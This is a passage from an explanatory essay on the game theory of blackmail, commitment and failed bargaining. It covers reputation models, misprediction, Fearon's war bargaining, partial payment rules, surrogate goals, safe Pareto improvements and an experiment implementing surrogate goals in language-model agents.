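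Even a patient target faces this threshold. If it values the future almost as much as the present, deterrence requires the reputation it gains by refusing to last long enough, on average, to make up for the loss from refusing. In the running example, that means an average of at least nine encounters without threats before bad news brings the blackmailers back. This is hard to achieve because when a target with a poor reputation refuses, its reputation rises to only 5% above the level at which threats resume, so slightly bad news can undo the gain. If an impatient target values each encounter at less than 90% of the one before, even permanent peace would not make up for the extra 90 it loses by refusing, so it will pay the first blackmailer who asks.

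### When both sides might be tough

In Kreps and Wilson's second model, one blackmailer returns repeatedly to the same target, and each side is unsure whether the other is tough. A tough blackmailer would gain from making a threat even if the target refused. A blackmailer who makes no threat reveals weakness, as does a target who pays. A weak blackmailer may therefore keep making threats and a weak target may keep refusing, each losing in every round and hoping the other will give in first.

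Kreps and Wilson compare this to Chicken. In each round, a weak party gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out. A weak party that holds out loses something now, but the small chance that the other side is about to give in exactly offsets the loss. As the fight goes on, each side becomes more convinced that the other is tough. Every weak party eventually gives in, but if both are tough, the fight never stops.

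They solve a version in which the encounters follow each other continuously. Let *p* be the chance that the target is tough and *q* the chance that the blackmailer is. The contest is balanced when

*q* = *p*^*c*, where *c* = *b* / ((1 − *b*)*a*).

If *q* is higher than this, a weak target gives in at once with the probability that makes refusing raise *p* to the balanced level. If *q* is lower, a weak blackmailer may give in at once. The exponent *c* compares what each side stands to gain with what it loses by fighting. With the payoffs of Mechanical Blackmail, where both sides lose the same amount from exposure, *c* is almost exactly 1, so the party more likely to be tough has the advantage.

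The derivation of this formula doesn't need *a* to be above 1, so the formula also applies to the running example, where *c* is 180. Suppose the target has a 10% chance of being tough and the blackmailer only 1%. The target would need about a 97.5% chance of being tough for the contest to be balanced, so a weak target gives in immediately about 99.7% of the time. The blackmailer wins despite being ten times less likely to be tough, because the blackmailer loses very little by fighting compared with the prize.

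This sort of contest requires both sides to have a reputation worth protecting. A blackmailer who will make only one threat has little reason to hold out to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson find that when a new challenger arrives each time and all the challengers are of the same type, a weak first challenger nearly always stays out.

A target may also face two blackmailers at once, with a single reputation to protect against both. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a central player who bargains with two others over dividing gains, where any of the three might be someone who never concedes. Everyone sees every concession, so giving way to one opponent shows the other that the central player is flexible. If the central player starts out at least as likely to be stubborn as either opponent, the result is the same as in two separate disputes. But if one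 opponent has the strongest reputation of the three, the central player never does better than in separate disputes, and does strictly worse if its reputation lies between those of its opponents. The stronger opponent can wait while the other two fight, and the weaker opponent gains from the central player's dispute with the stronger one. The payoffs would differ for blackmail, which destroys value instead of dividing it, but a target who publicly pays one blackmailer would also find it harder to look stubborn to another.

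All of these models depend on their assumptions about how irrational people behave. Earlier bargaining models tied a stubborn player to one fixed demand, which led to a single prediction. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) lets stubborn players choose their opening demand, but they still cannot give way afterward. A rational player can then end up with any feasible payoff, even if stubborn players are very rare. The same demand can be a sign of resolve in one equilibrium and of bluffing in another, depending on who people expect to make it.

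Kreps and Wilson thought a theorist might be able to get almost any result by cleverly choosing what small suspicion the players start with about each other. For example, a suspicion that some targets are stubborn helps targets who refuse, while a suspicion that some blackmailers are reckless helps blackmailers. On choosing which suspicion to put into the model, they wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this."

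## How can wrong models of each other block a settlement?

People who know little about an opponent often start by suspecting that the opponent thinks as they do. One explanation of failed blackmail is that both sides make this assumption. A rational target sees that threatening someone who will refuse is pointless, and assumes that the blackmailer sees this too. An irrational blackmailer would pay if threatened, and assumes that the target would too. By the time they learn otherwise, the blackmailer has made the threat, the target has refused, and neither gets what they wanted.

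An irrational agent can model a rational one correctly, but this explanation assumes that people expect everyone else to be as rational or irrational as they are. A blackmailer with an uncontrollable temper may know that a former colleague stays calm and never pays, while a calm blackmailer may misjudge the same colleague. The blackmail fails because somebody's prediction is wrong, and irrationality is only one possible cause of that error.

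Predicting others by asking what one would do in their place can prevent a threat. A blackmailer who would refuse to pay expects a refusal and makes no threat, even if the target would have paid. The method also gives correct predictions when the two people are alike. It fails badly when a blackmailer who would pay if threatened meets a target who, as a blackmailer, would back down if refused. The blackmailer expects payment and installs the device. The target doesn't believe anyone would carry out such a threat, so the target refuses and the device releases the files.

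### Four mistakes that can release the files

A blackmailer and a target can be wrong about each other in at least four ways. In the running example, any of these mistakes can lead to −1 for the blackmailer and −100 for the target:

- **Payoffs.** The blackmailer thinks that paying would cost the target 10. In fact it would bankrupt the target, at a cost of 110, so the target prefers to lose 100.
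- **Decision procedure.** The blackmailer knows the payoffs but expects the target to follow causal decision theory and pay. The target follows functional decision theory, or is too proud to pay, and refuses.
- **Commitment.** The target thinks there is only a 5% chance that the device works. Refusing then seems to cost 5 on average, which is less than the 10 it would cost to pay.
- **Being modelled accurately.** The target always refuses and believes that the blackmailer knows this, but the blackmailer has never looked.

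The last mistake is the least obvious, because the target can be right about its own policy and still misread the threat:

1. The target adopts a firm policy of refusal. It assumes that anyone planning to blackmail it would ask around first and find out.
2. The blackmailer asks nobody. They believe that 98% of people pay, so they expect a threat to gain them 20 × 0.98 − 1 × 0.02 = 19.58, and they install the device.
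3. The target receives the threat and reasons that the blackmailer must know it will refuse. Someone who knew that would lose 1 by installing a real device but nothing by bluffing, so the target concludes that the device is fake.
4. The target refuses, and the device releases the files.

Both parties reasoned sensibly from what they believed. The blackmailer would not have made the threat if they had known about the target's policy. If the target had known that the blackmailer hadn't looked at that policy, it would have had no reason to think the device was fake. Because the target was confident that its policy deters blackmailers, it was less able to recognise a real threat.

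### What should the target infer from an unexpected threat?

An accurate, selective blackmailer would not threaten a target that will refuse. If a target expects to refuse and believes it faces such a blackmailer, receiving a threat shows that it was wrong about something. The blackmailer may be bluffing, may have misread the target, or may threaten everyone. The blackmailer may also have correctly predicted that the target will pay.

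A threat that reaches a refuser is probably real, even if some blackmailers bluff. Suppose that out of 1,000 blackmailers, 50 threaten everyone, 900 are selective but misread one refuser in twenty, and 50 have no device and always bluff. A refuser then receives 145 threats, of which 95, or about 66%, are real. That is far above the 10% at which paying becomes the better act. Refusing is still the slightly better policy, however, if all 1,000 would threaten a known payer.

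An unexpected threat can also change the target's view of blackmailers in general. Suppose the target thought there was a 95% chance that blackmailers predict well and threaten only 1% of refusers, and a 5% chance that they threaten everyone without predicting who will refuse. After one threat, the probability that they threaten everyone rises from 5% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 84%. The target should then doubt that its policy of refusing will deter the next blackmailer.

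This calculation works only if the target had assigned a nonzero probability to a refuser receiving a threat. If the target was certain this would never happen, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero and gives no updated belief.

Game theorists have argued about a similar problem. Suppose there is no device, and making a threat lowers the blackmailer's payoff by 1 because of the risk of arrest. Backward induction then rules out any threat. If the target receives one anyway, it is supposed to refuse because a rational blackmailer would back down, but a rational blackmailer would not have made the threat.

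Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that players follow backward induction if their rationality is common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann assumed that players would act rationally at every point in the game, including points they know they will never reach.

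In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore objects that a rational player follows the expected path only because of what would happen if they left it. A player who left it would be behaving irrationally, and the others would be foolish to ignore that when choosing their response. Binmore concludes that a model of a player must allow for both rational and irrational behaviour.

In a three-move centipede game, Ann and Bob take turns to stop or pass. If Ann stops at once, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If she passes and Bob stops, she gets 1 and he gets 4. If both pass and Ann then stops, she gets 4 and he gets 3. By backward induction, Ann stops at once. Binmore points to another equilibrium, in which Ann still stops at once but Bob would have passed one time in three. Passing would then give her 1 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 2 on average, the same as stopping.

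Blackmail without a device has a similar equilibrium, in which the blackmailer makes no threat. If threatened, the target would pay one time in twenty, so, as with the bluffers, the blackmailer would gain nothing on average by threatening. The target's plan is also reasonable if a blackmailer who threatens anyway has a 10% chance of carrying out the threat.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, considers the objection unsound and shows how to avoid it in that game. The new proof assumes only that players are rational at the points they actually reach. Suppose Ann's second turn were the last point they could reach. Bob, who moves just before it, would know that she would stop there, so he would do better to stop first. They therefore can't reach her second turn, and the same argument shows that they can't get past her first.

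Aumann notes that this weaker assumption is not enough in every game, and it isn't enough for blackmail. If the blackmailer makes a threat and the target pays, the blackmailer never has to decide whether to carry it out. So under the weaker assumption the blackmailer can still plan to carry out the threat, however irrational that would be, and a target who expects this does better by paying.

Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, find that to play backward induction, players need to know that everyone will be rational at later moves, but not that everyone was rational at earlier ones. So a target can safely refuse a foolish threat if it knows that the blackmailer will be sensible from then on. But the foolish threat itself gives the target a reason to doubt that.

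Some of the dispute comes from different readings of the same words. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved a result that seems to contradict Aumann's. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) shows that the two differ over what it means to suppose that a player reached some point in the game. Binmore argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is reinterpreted. But Binmore's earlier objection matters more to a target who has already received a threat, because Aumann's theorem implies that the threat won't come, and the target needs to know what to do now that it has.

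### Two commitments that can't both succeed

Two sides can also reason well about each other and still fail to settle because neither knows whether the other can back down. The economist Vincent Crawford modelled this in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates his model with slightly different payoffs. Two players dividing a prize worth 1 announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than 1, each player privately learns their own penalty for backing down, which is either zero or more than the whole prize. Each then chooses whether to stick to their demand, and if both do, they get nothing.

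Let *q* be the probability that a player faces the high cost, independently of the other. Dutta shows that there is always an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability *q*², or 16% of the time if *q* is 0.4. Both players know these odds, and each makes a high demand, hoping that only the other will be able to back down. If *q* is below 1/2, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

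Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) show in *Disagreement and Authority* that players can fail to agree even when the size of the prize and both players' rationality are common knowledge. In their model, each player can make an irrevocable commitment that slightly reduces their own payoff. In the only symmetric equilibrium, disagreement is very likely. There are also two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in each, one player gets the whole prize.

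A simplified version shows why disagreement is so likely. Suppose the players split the prize equally if neither commits, a lone committed player takes everything, and both get nothing if both commit. Let *c* be the cost of committing and *x* the probability that the other player commits. Committing gives 1 − *x* − *c* on average, and not committing gives (1 − *x*)/2. These are equal when

*x* = 1 − 2*c*.

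If committing reduces a player's payoff by 0.05, each player commits 90% of the time, and they fail to agree 81% of the time. A smaller reduction makes failure more likely.

Dutta also describes a version that Ellingsen and Miettinen published in 2008, in which attempts to commit succeed with fixed probabilities. In this version, both players demand the whole prize, so they fail to agree whenever both attempts succeed. The economists Miettinen and Perea note that the original result depends on the assumptions that players can't undo their commitments and can attempt them only before negotiating.

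These results don't carry over directly to blackmail. A bargainer who commits without the other's knowledge may still gain if the other turns out to be free to give way, but a target who secretly commits to refusing deters nobody and so gains nothing. The blackmailer also needs the target to know about its commitment. Each side therefore has a strong reason to announce a commitment, whether or not it has made one.

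### Why don't the parties just tell each other?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks a similar question about why rational states ever fight when a deal would leave both better off. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

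The argument that a deal exists depends on three assumptions. First, each side has a true probability of winning, and the states know that it exists even if they disagree about what it is. Second, the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Third, they can divide whatever they are fighting over, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

Private information can keep two states from finding a deal that both prefer to war. If each state is sure that it would win, war seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both that much. But Fearon points out that private information doesn't fully explain the war, because the states could avoid it by sharing what they know. They don't share it because each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight.

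In one of Fearon's models, one state decides how much territory to seize without knowing how costly the other would find a war. The more it takes, the more it gains if the other gives in, but the greater the risk of war. If its own costs are not too high, its best choice involves some risk. Letting the other state first announce what it would fight for makes no difference if the announcement costs nothing. Every state would make whichever announcement led to the smallest seizure, so the first state learns nothing from it. (This result leaves out equilibria in which the first state chooses its demand at random.)

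A blackmailer can face the same problem. Suppose that half of all targets would lose 100 if exposed, the other half would lose only 15, and only the target knows which group it is in. As in the running example, the blackmailer gains 2 for every 1 that paying costs the target, and the device carries out the threat whenever a target refuses. Every target would meet a demand that cost it 14, which would give the blackmailer 28. Only half would meet a demand that cost 99, but that demand would give the blackmailer an average of (198 − 1)/2 = 98.5, so the blackmailer makes it. The targets with less to lose refuse and lose 15, although the smaller demand would have left both them and the blackmailer better off. These targets could say that exposure would do them little harm, but the targets with more to lose could say the same.

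Fearon finds this pattern in the crisis of July 1914. Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. German leaders discounted the warnings because they knew Russia would want to look determined whether or not it was. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

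Talk might matter less if each side could learn to predict the other by watching its actions. Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games perfectly rational players can't learn to do this.

The argument applies to a gang that collects each ransom at one of two places while the police choose one to watch. The police want to be where the gang is, and the gang wants to avoid them. Neither side knows exactly how much the other values each result. Suppose the police predict which place the gang will use and, being rational, go there. If the gang also predicts well, it foresees this and uses the other place, so the police's prediction is wrong. Both sides can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows the probabilities.

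A rational player chooses at random only when the two options are exactly equally good, given what they predict. If their payoffs could have been any numbers within some range, the probability of an exact tie is zero. So at least one side is always making a bad prediction. This argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young use a longer proof for players who also care about the future.

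Their theorem concerns two-player games that are nearly zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. In every equilibrium of the underlying zero-sum game, both players must use all their actions some of the time. Each player's payoffs change slightly at random once, at the start, and only that player sees the changes. The players then repeat the game forever, and each learns about the other only from past actions. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that they never settle near an equilibrium. An outsider might still notice regular patterns in their average behaviour.

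The theorem shows that rational opponents need not become accurate predictors just by gaining experience of each other. It doesn't refute the argument that an accurate predictor would leave a refuser alone. The theorem doesn't cover the running example, which is far from zero-sum and has two main equilibria in which nobody randomises. It also doesn't apply to a blackmailer who can read the target's source code, because that blackmailer has more to go on than past actions, although two programs that try to predict each other by simulation may never halt.

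Foster and Young contrast their theorem with a more hopeful result from 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. John Nachbar pointed out that this condition may be hard to meet in practice. For example, a target who is certain that every blackmailer is selective doesn't meet it when facing an indiscriminate one.

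### What can talk, evidence and delay correct?

Talking can correct a mistake that both parties want to correct, such as the target misreading the amount or sending the money to the wrong account. It helps much less with the four mistakes described earlier, because a target will say that it can't afford to pay, or that it never pays, whether or not this is true, and a blackmailer will say that the device works even if there isn't one.

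Evidence that is hard to fake can help correct wrong models. A target might show its accounts, and a blackmailer might show the device. But a blackmailer who shows how the device works may also show the target how to disable it. Fearon describes a similar problem before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, and sharing it might have persuaded Russia to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and a state that reveals its capabilities and plans may do worse if war comes.

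A party can also make its claims more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops. This signal is informative only if a less determined party might not have sent it. Actions that create a real risk of war easily meet this condition, so Fearon concludes that a rational state may take such a risk just to show that it is willing to fight. Costly signals can therefore make war more likely, even though they convey real information.

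Delay helps bargainers settle if their commitments wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies bargainers whose commitments end at random times and who can then make new ones. The bargainers start with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment has ended. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the agreement.

Delay also gives each side time to see how much the other would lose by backing down. Dutta's example is a dispute in India between the activist Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. At first, neither side knew whom the public would support. Hazare then attracted so much support that he would have lost a lot of credibility by backing down. The government had less to lose, and it eventually gave way.

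In a related model, Dutta finds that two sides always agree if they face the same cost of backing down, that cost could take any value in a continuous range, and both learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A larger demand makes it harder for the other side to give in, so each would rather make the smaller of two incompatible demands. The result fails if the cost can only be either zero or greater than the whole prize. Delay also doesn't help against a device that will release the files on Friday regardless of what anyone has learned by then.

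Some mistakes last because one party benefits from them or would have to reveal something to correct them. In July 1914, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking directly what Britain would do in a war. According to Fearon, he wanted to hide how strongly Germany was backing Austria, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that he needed to warn Germany more strongly. By then it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

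A target may also benefit from failing to understand a threat. Schelling observed that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone too unintelligent to understand it. A blackmailer who knows that the target won't understand has no reason to make the threat. But a blackmailer who wrongly assumes that the target has understood will install the device and wait for a payment that the target won't make.

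## Is there a rational response between always paying and always refusing?

A target that always refuses loses 100 to every blackmailer who mispredicts it or doesn't care what it will do, while one that always pays loses 10 to anyone who asks. The target can instead pay some of the time, but not often enough to make threats profitable, or arrange for a refused threat to do less damage.

### Paying some of the time

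Yudkowsky's way of dealing with someone who insists on an unfair share is easiest to see in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the responder accepts $5 or more and rejects anything less, the proposer has a reason to offer $5, but the responder gets nothing if the proposer offers $4 anyway.

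The responder does better by accepting the $4 slightly less than 5/6 of the time. A proposer who tries to keep $6 then averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so an equal split is still the proposer's best offer. The responder averages about $3.33 instead of nothing. An offer of $1 would leave the proposer with $9, so the responder accepts it slightly less than 5/9 of the time. The rejections only take away the profit from claiming more than one thinks is fair. They aren't retaliation, since the proposer may honestly have a different idea of what is fair.

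The same rule works for any demand. Let G be what the demander gains if the other side yields, L what the demander loses if it doesn't, and F what the demander would get from a fair outcome. If the other side yields with probability *y*, the demand earns G*y* − L(1 − *y*) on average. This is less than F when

*y* < (F + L)/(G + L).

In one version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, both get 0, and if they crash, each loses 100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver 2 on average, which seems fair. Against an opponent who insists on going straight, a driver can swerve up to 102/105 of the time, or about 97%, without letting the opponent average more than 2. At 97%, the opponent averages 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85. The driver loses about 4 on average, whereas one who never swerved would lose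 100.

In the running example, the fair result is that nobody makes a threat, so F is 0, and the blackmailer loses only 1 from a failed threat. The target can therefore pay less than 1/21 of the time, which matches the break-even refusal rate of 20/21. If a blackmailer threatens anyway, a target at this limit loses about 95.7 on average, only slightly less than the 100 it would lose by always refusing.

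| Case | G | L | F | Yield less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, 6:4 demand | 6 | 0 | 5 | 83% |
| Chicken | 5 | 100 | 2 | 97% |
| Running example | 20 | 1 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 99.9% |

The method generally helps more in bargaining than in blackmail. A bargainer who asks for too much risks losing a fair share, so occasional refusals are enough to discourage excessive demands. A blackmailer has no fair share to lose, so the target can sometimes pay without encouraging threats only if a failed threat leaves the blackmailer worse off than making no threat.

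In Mechanical Blackmail, a target can pay nearly always and still deter the blackmailer. A letter sent by mistake then costs the target about $2,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 it costs a target who always refuses. Always refusing is better than always paying only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than 0.1% of refusers. For a target who refuses just often enough to deter, that threshold rises to about 50%. Refusing so rarely leaves no room for error, but even a target who refused 1% of the time would do better than one who always paid, as long as the blackmailer made mistakes less than about 9% of the time. Refusing seems so horrible in this case largely because we assume the target must refuse every time.

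### What the target has to know

The target needs to know the blackmailer's payoffs. Suppose it believes the blackmailer loses 10 when a threat fails, but the true loss is 1. It will think it can pay almost a third of the time without making threats profitable, and each threat will earn the blackmailer about 6 on average. A target that knows nothing about the blackmailer's payoffs and wants to discourage threats would do better to always refuse.

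The rule also doesn't determine what is fair. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises an earlier version of the idea, which Yudkowsky posted in 2013. It gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited. Yudkowsky's principle was to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. Two people who honestly disagree about what is fair can then still reach a deal most of the time. If Ann believes in equal shares and Bob believes he has earned $6 of the $10, they fail to agree about one time in six. If Ann thought she deserved $8, she would accept Bob's $4 offer less than a third of the time. She gains nothing by exaggerating her fair share if Bob follows the same rule, but she would gain against someone who accepts everything.

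Some demands that look like blackmail, such as the small creditor's threat to sue, have a fair claim behind them. If a blackmailer in the running example had a fair claim worth 5 to them, the limit would rise from 1/21 to 6/21, or about 29%. The target's policy therefore depends on whether the claim is fair, a moral question that simply refusing threats was supposed to avoid.

Finally, the blackmailer must be able to see only the odds, not the random draw. Otherwise, as with the target who refuses 96% of the time, the blackmailer will threaten only when the target is going to pay. At the limit in the running example, the target would then lose less than 0.5 on average. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer would threaten 99.9% of the time and the target would lose $999 on average, almost as much as if it always paid. So a blackmailer who can predict the draw does the most damage in cases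 where the policy would otherwise be most useful.

Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A robot that chooses its move with its own random number generator gives no advantage to an opponent who can see only its odds, but it loses every game to one who can predict the generator. If the robot's owner instead picks at random among three robots that each always play the same move, even an opponent who can see only the chosen robot's odds will win every game. A target should therefore draw at random after the threat arrives, using a source of randomness that the blackmailer can't predict. It must also accept the result, although a target that has drawn "refuse" and faces a loss of 100 will be tempted to draw again.

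Even a blackmailer who can see only the odds that a target will pay may have no reason to look at them. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks Alice for a loan. If Alice is going to inspect the robot, its owner can have it cheat just often enough to leave her no profit, so the inspection isn't worth the effort. They prove that seeing the odds never helps when the simulated party sees the other's move before acting, as a target of blackmail does. If every target pays as often as it safely can, a blackmailer gains nothing by looking at the odds.

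### Giving the blackmailer something harmless to destroy

A target that pays some of the time still suffers the full loss whenever it refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat. A surrogate goal is meant to reduce that loss. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

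In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she would find the sphere horrifying, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, she survives.

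In the running example, suppose the target employs a negotiator to decide whether to pay. The negotiator's contract makes them mind the blackmailer burning some of the blackmailer's own banknotes exactly as much as the release of the files. Either act costs the blackmailer 1. The negotiator refuses one in five threats of each kind.

| | Blackmailer's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to release the files | 15.8 | −28 |
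| Threat to burn the banknotes | 15.8 | −8 |

With a surrogate goal, the target still pays four times in five, and the blackmailer loses just as much when a threat fails. But the target no longer loses 100 when it refuses. The surrogate goal therefore protects the target when the two sides misjudge each other. It doesn't stop blackmail or reduce the target's payments.

The substitute should be something that hardly ever happens otherwise, or the target will waste effort preventing it. Alice could instead care about the sphere only if someone makes it as a threat, but she would then have to tell threats from trades. The blackmailer also shouldn't be able to carry out the original threat and the substitute with a single act. Baumann also suggests letting the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that a blackmailer who wants a bigger threat will threaten to make a bigger sphere rather than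 add a death threat.

The blackmailer also has to believe in the new goal. Alice has a reason to announce it before she adopts it, but once she cares about spheres, she would rather nobody knew. If Bob thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life as before, and she is no worse off. A software agent whose goals others can inspect would have less trouble convincing a blackmailer. Few people can choose to care about platinum spheres. But Baumann tentatively suggests that anger at the burning of a flag may work like a surrogate goal for a country's real interests.

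Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar scheme independently, objected that an agent with such a goal would want to change it again. Once Alice cares about spheres, she has the same reason to protect them with another substitute, or to stop caring about them. Baumann replied that Alice could also come to care about keeping her new goals. An agent that chooses whole policies would not need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of responding to threats about spheres as if they were threats to its life.

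### Why the blackmailer must not lose by the change

Protecting the blackmailer's income matters because the blackmailer decides which threat to make. If burning the banknotes cost the blackmailer 5 instead of 1, threatening to burn them would earn 15 on average, less than the 15.8 from threatening to release the files. The blackmailer would go back to threatening to release the files, and the negotiator's contract would protect nobody.

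Baumann adds that a change that hurts blackmailers gives them a reason to punish people who make it. They would target what those people originally cared about, since that is what could deter someone still deciding whether to adopt a surrogate goal. A policy of never paying carries the same risk, as the extortionist who makes an example of refusers shows. A change that helps blackmailers is also bad because it attracts more threats. If carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal took no effort or resources, blackmailers would profit from threatening anyone with even a small chance of paying.

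The ideal substitute would be exactly as attractive to threaten as the original. That is hard to arrange because the two sides may not know what resources each threat would take to carry out, a problem Baumann discusses in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. The resources needed may also change over time or differ between blackmailers. One remedy is to make the negotiator care slightly more about the substitute than about the files. This gives the blackmailer a small incentive to threaten the substitute, even though the threat might not frighten anyone.

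### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves everyone at least as well off as before. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they can agree to it without predicting the outcome.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who can send an army to claim the desert or hold back. If both claim it, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. Nobody knows how the representatives will play.

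The countries can agree to send only their leaders, with no armies, and to reward the representatives as if a clash between leaders were a war. The representatives' rewards are then the same as before, so they should make the same choices. But if those choices would have led to war, two unarmed leaders now make rival claims instead, and each country gets 1. Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

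If each representative would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in sixteen. The agreement then raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds to know that they can't lose by agreeing, but they do have to assume that the representatives ignore options that are always worse than another, and that the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way.

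A fair-split rule needs more agreement than this. Two drivers in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve will both see a coin toss as a loss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by having the players first play a version of the game on paper, whose result determines what they do in the real game. The players can also promise each other payments. In the paper's example, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would normally never choose this option.

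| Result on paper | Ordinary payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

When only the first driver goes straight on paper, the second concedes in reality and the first hands over 3 of the 8. Every payoff under the agreement is 2.5 plus half the ordinary payoff. This doesn't change which choices are best responses, so the drivers should play the paper version just as they would have played the original. Both gain from the agreement even if each still believes that the other will swerve. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments makes such improvements more common and larger.

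The countries' problem reappears if several safe improvements are available and each side prefers a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever one the other side demands and still end up better off than with none. Some people may reject a one-sided scheme that leaves them worse off, because they resent being manipulated or want a reputation for resisting it. This is another reason for a surrogate goal to leave the blackmailer's position unchanged.

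### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI language models can respond to a substitute threat as they would to a real one. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

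The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, teaches the model to answer the substitute threat as it would the real one.
- A three-step procedure has the model detect a substitute threat, translate it into the corresponding real threat and respond to the translation, each in a separate conversation.
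- A variant of this procedure uses a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The conversations are separate so that the model choosing the response isn't told that the threat is harmless. If it were told, it might refuse more often, which would give a blackmailer reason to prefer the real threat.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. Fine-tuning came closest to matching the responses to real threats, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models they tested. But GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, and gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios under the three-step procedure.

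Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they didn't, and fine-tuning by about 9%. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some general tests, mainly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4 scored about as well as before. They conclude that the three-step procedure is the best overall.

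In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made it trivial to treat both kinds alike. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions to produce more varied responses and to discourage giving in to pointless threats. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so their error rates matter less than the finding that separate conversations limit side effects. The experiment also had no blackmailer who could choose between threats, so it shows that a model can treat the two threats alike, but not that a blackmailer would switch to the harmless one.

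### Would both sides agree to it?

A scheme can leave both sides better off and still change how they bargain. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes three reasons someone might decline to join. The other side might join and then demand more because conflict has become less harmful. The other side might also stay out and bargain harder against those who join. Or the two sides might insist on different schemes.

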